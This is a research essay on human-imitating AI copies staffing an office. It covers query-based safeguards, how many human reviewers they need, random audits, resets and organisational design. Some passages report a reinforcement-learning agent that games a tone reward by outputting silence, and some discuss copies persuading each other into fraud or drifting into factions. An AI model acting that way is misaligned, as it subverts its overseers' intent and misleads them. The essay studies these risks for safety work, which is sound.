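The theorems cover one imitator in an environment, meaning whatever produces the imitator's next input. The environment can be almost anything and need never restart, so it could include other copies of the imitator. The bounds on unlikely events also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness. Neither the environment nor the human may respond differently to an earlier action depending on whether the imitator or the human chose it.

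Developers could freeze 9,999 copies and let one more keep learning at its own desk, with the clerk on call. The frozen copies respond only to the messages they receive, so the environment is fair. But the guarantee compares the learning copy with how the clerk would act at that desk, among the same 9,999 copies. If the frozen copies would talk her into approving a fraud, the guarantee doesn't rule out that they would talk the learning copy into it too.

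The condition fails if all the copies learn from a shared pool of answers, because an answer from the clerk at one desk then slightly changes every other copy, while the same message from the imitator would not. It also fails if the clerk takes five minutes to answer and other copies respond to the delay.

It would be better to treat the whole office as a single imitator that writes every message in turn, with only the outside world as its environment. Each question would go to a person in the relevant post. The theorems would then make the comparison that matters, between the office of copies and the same office staffed by people. But the factors of 1 + θ would multiply across every message in the office. If the chances of asking add up to q, an event can become up to exp(q) times as likely as it would be among people. That is about 148 times when q is 5 and nearly 500 million times when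 q is 20.

Events that people in those posts would never cause stay ruled out however large q becomes. This is an advantage over an ordinary imitator, for which the earlier limit on such events had reached 86% after 2,000 messages. But it depends on people being able to step into any post in an office of 10,000 as if they had always worked there.

### What an ordinary imitator might do in a new situation

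An imitator that never queries its demonstrator has to act even where its data gives little guidance. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues examine the consequences for a reinforcement learner penalized for deviating from an imitator. Their idealized imitator treats every computable policy as a candidate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

Any candidate that fits the clerk's archive has an altered version with an added instruction to do something quite different once some event first happens. Until then, the two versions make identical predictions, so the archive contains no evidence to distinguish them. If the instruction takes 20 extra bits, the altered version has 2^−20, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. After the event, the imitator therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of following the instruction, even if the clerk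 never would.

More data barely helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It gives the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An office staffed by imitators would encounter many unprecedented events, such as a day when no person writes anything.

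A one-in-a-million chance of the behavior matters little if the imitator's actions are only sampled, but a reinforcement learner can learn to choose it. In this example, switching to the behavior adds about 14 nats of divergence from the imitator, after which continuing it adds almost none.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this pattern in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written dialogue, with the model Mixtral playing the student, and rewarded the agent when the student's replies were positive in tone. They also capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral's own predictions. With a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the agent's first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more.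 Silences were no rarer in longer dialogues with the same cap.

With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. But 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real dialogues has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The experiment supports the claim that a learner can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behavior with few nats, but it doesn't test the claim about first-time events.

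A plain imitator doesn't search for high rewards, so none of this refutes Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation alone is probably safe. But an office of plain imitators can search without reinforcement learning. If one of them picks the best of 22,000 drafts, there is about a 63% chance that the drafts include a kind that turns up once in 22,000. And if the office sends 10 million messages a day, one-in-a-million behavior will appear about ten times a day even without any search.

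The paper proposes keeping the learner close to the cautious imitator from the earlier work. Because that imitator never overestimates how likely the human is to take an action, any policy within a given divergence of it is at least as close to the human. Sometimes no action will qualify, and the learner then has to stop or ask. Nobody has tested this because the cautious imitator requires too much computation. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

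### What the person on call can know

Wei Dai raised several objections to Cohen's 2019 plan that apply to most safeguards in which people step in. One was that fast copies read much more than people can. If the people who give answers have seen only part of the record, the candidates that predict them best will ignore the rest, so the imitator learns to forget most of what it reads. Cohen accepted this and withdrew his suggestion that copies could learn new skills from textbooks, though he thought they could still do the other jobs competently.

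The person also joins in the middle of a task. Dai asked how anyone could give a good programming lesson after seeing only a small part of the program. Cohen answered that the person could look up the message that started the project, read the comments and documentation, and then write a large piece of the program as a single action. In the accounts office, a well-kept file on each invoice would serve the same purpose. But as Dai noted, people who have only notes don't program as well as people who remember what they were doing, and an accurate imitator would copy the weaker performance.

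Being called in also changes people, because they remember the decision they have just made. Most candidate models would not predict this, since people see so few of the steps. Dai suggested telling the imitator when people had stepped in, and Cohen agreed that this would work. Cohen also thought the imitator could simply allow for a small chance that the person remembers. Dai answered that a candidate that always assumed the person remembered the last step would then predict much better, so its weight would jump. If the imitator predicted these jumps, its estimate of how much it would learn might be high enough that it called somebody in at every step.

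Telling the imitator when people have stepped in is sensible, but it conflicts with the later theorems. If the clerk's answers depend on which earlier decisions were hers, the fairness condition fails and the bounds on unlikely events no longer hold. The proof that questions become rarer is still valid.

### How many people it takes

Suppose 10,000 copies of an imitator each send 1,000 messages a day and refer one message in 1,000 to a person, who spends five minutes on it. The 10,000 daily referrals take about 833 hours, enough work for about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Five minutes may be too little, because reading the last hundred messages takes 40 minutes at 100 words per message and 250 words a minute.

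| Share of messages referred | People needed at 5 minutes each | People needed at 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 83 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 104 | 833 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,042 | 8,333 |

One person for every hundred copies is affordable for many kinds of work. The delay from referring questions to people is also tolerable if someone is always available. A chain of 10,000 one-second calls takes 2.8 hours, and ten five-minute referrals would add 50 minutes.

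These figures are based on referrals arriving evenly. If an unfamiliar announcement reaches all the copies at once, their referrals could use up the day's staff time in a minute. Developers could have a person answer once on behalf of all the copies, but then any mistake in that answer would reach all of them.

The referral rate should fall as the imitator learns, unless the office keeps drifting into new situations. If the candidates need ten human answers before they agree about a new kind of situation, and the copies create 1,000 new kinds a day, the office will need its 104 people for as long as this continues. The proof that questions eventually become rarer offers little reassurance, because its limit on the total is so high. Developers could watch the referral rate for signs of drift, but cutting staff because the rate seems too high would remove the safeguard while the copies are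 facing new situations.

### Checking messages at random

Dai also described an alternative, based on an idea of Christiano's, in which randomly selected calls go to people. A person answers each one without seeing the copy's answer, and developers train the imitator on the result. As with DAgger, the new data comes from situations that the imitator actually encounters. The method doesn't need an estimate of uncertainty, so it can reveal mistakes that all the candidates share. Dai was unsure whether it was better or worse than Cohen's rule.

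Random checks measure common errors well but are poor at catching rare ones. If 10,000 checks find no serious error, the true rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 3,000 serious errors a day among 10 million messages. At five minutes each, the checks would need the same 104 people. The copies can keep working without waiting for the results, but people will then find errors only after the messages have gone out. It would make sense to have some staff do random checks and the rest review decisions the imitator is unsure about.

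None of these safeguards prevents human error. A person who replaces one of the forty clerks for a single decision will probably also assume that someone else has checked the fraudulent invoice, and the developers will then train the copies on that mistake.

### Short lives and fresh copies

One proposed safeguard is to limit how long each copy runs. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay replying to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers billions of copies of well-meaning people running at 100 times human speed. It suggests that no copy should run for more than twenty subjective years, which would take 73 days at that speed, and that most of the population should be less than one subjective year old, or under four days. Every older copy could then have a younger one watching it.

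Keeping most of the population that young would leave the office with very few experienced staff, and the newcomers would have to supervise them. If the population is stable and each copy stops after either one year or twenty, fewer than one in 19 can stay past the first year to keep that majority.

Resets can greatly reduce drift. In the earlier example where copies rarely recovered, about 91% of messages were eventually off-pattern. If developers replace a copy after 20 messages on average, the chance of recovery rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and the off-pattern share falls to about 16%. This works only if the new copy starts with a clean thread, because otherwise it may pick up the off-pattern behavior from what it reads.

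One commenter on the essay objected that the same text might corrupt every fresh copy. Regular resets would then favor whatever text is best at corrupting new copies. In response, the essay suggests giving each copy slightly different filters and paraphrasing software, so that a message that corrupts one copy may fail on others. Paraphrasing would probably stop an attack that depends on exact wording, but a persuasive argument could still work after being reworded.

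The essay also proposes a test in which fresh copies keep joining a long conversation between AIs. Each new copy would read only the last few messages, watch for signs that the others were losing track, and perhaps be able to replace them. The author expected such a conversation to stay fairly normal but eventually go in circles. Researchers could try this cheaply with the chat models that drifted into emoji and spiritual language.

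Short lives address human failures that develop over time, such as growing ambition or loyalty to a faction. But they make failures of understanding worse. Yudkowsky objected that people who work for a day can't grasp what they are part of. Short lives also put a careful developer at a disadvantage. Another commenter argued that fast enough resets could presumably prevent drift, but that whoever didn't keep resetting their AI would win in a conflict. The author agreed that relying on such a collective would be irresponsible, and claimed only that doing so was not overwhelmingly likely to end in disaster.

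### More people, and more kinds of people

A firm could also require people to write a fixed share of all messages. If that share is s, total output can't exceed 1/s times what the people write, however many copies the firm runs. With a 5% share, ten people could support only about four copies running at fifty times human speed. An office of 10,000 such copies would need about 26,000 people.

The human messages would keep the inputs closer to the archive and might stop some errors from spreading. No one has proved how large the share of human messages has to be, and developers have not compared offices with different shares. Putting people where they can interrupt long chains would probably be more efficient. For example, a person could restart each thread from the original documents every 20 messages. People might also prevent some human failures if they can see the whole case, but they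 are less likely to if the firm gives them the same narrow view as the copies.

Another remedy for monoculture is to imitate several different people. Cohen suggested training one model on data from many households, with a label that identifies each one. Developers could then choose whom a copy imitates by adding the right label to its input, barely slowing the model. The main burden is collecting enough data about each person.

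Imitating a variety of people addresses human failures that come from shared blind spots. A clerk who misreads "payment within 30 days" might have a colleague who doesn't. But if one model imitates everyone, using a label for each person, it may not preserve such differences, as happened when the simulated drivers drifted towards an average style. Developers would need to check that the imitated clerks still make different mistakes after long exchanges with each other. Variety also won't correct a mistake that nearly everybody makes, and it brings disagreement. A commenter on the essay expected a large AI collective to split into warring parties, partly because copies that wanted more copies of themselves would come to outnumber the rest. Letting only humans decide how many copies of each person to run would limit that cause of conflict.

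### Borrowing arrangements that people have tried

Developers could divide the 10,000 copies into accounts departments of 30, each with a manager and an auditor, instead of inventing a single office for all of them. The departments would exchange only the reports that real departments exchange. Records of people working in such departments already exist, so the coverage gap would be smaller. Developers could also adopt existing remedies for known human failures, such as the rule that whoever enters an invoice can't approve its payment.

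This might slow the work less than it seems to. If all the copies in a department run fifty times faster than people, their exchanges with each other seem normally paced to them, but a supplier who answers the next day seems to take fifty days. Departments that deal mostly with people would have to slow down or handle many cases at once. The firm would also give up whatever it hoped to gain from closer cooperation among all 10,000 copies.

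Cohen preferred to let copies manage each other flexibly, because they could move resources where they were needed and change how they communicated. That may get more work done, but each reorganization could take them further from anything people have tried. A fixed structure would be safer until developers have evidence about the alternatives.

Even a familiar organizational structure may work less well when copies fill its roles. An auditor is useful partly because she thinks differently from the clerk, has a professional license to lose and can report fraud to somebody outside the firm. A copy of the clerk working as the auditor has none of these advantages. Developers would have to use imitations of real auditors for that role and give those imitations a way to reach a real person. For a structure with no human precedent, a trial with a few dozen people would show some of the ways people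 fail in it before thousands of copies repeated those failures.
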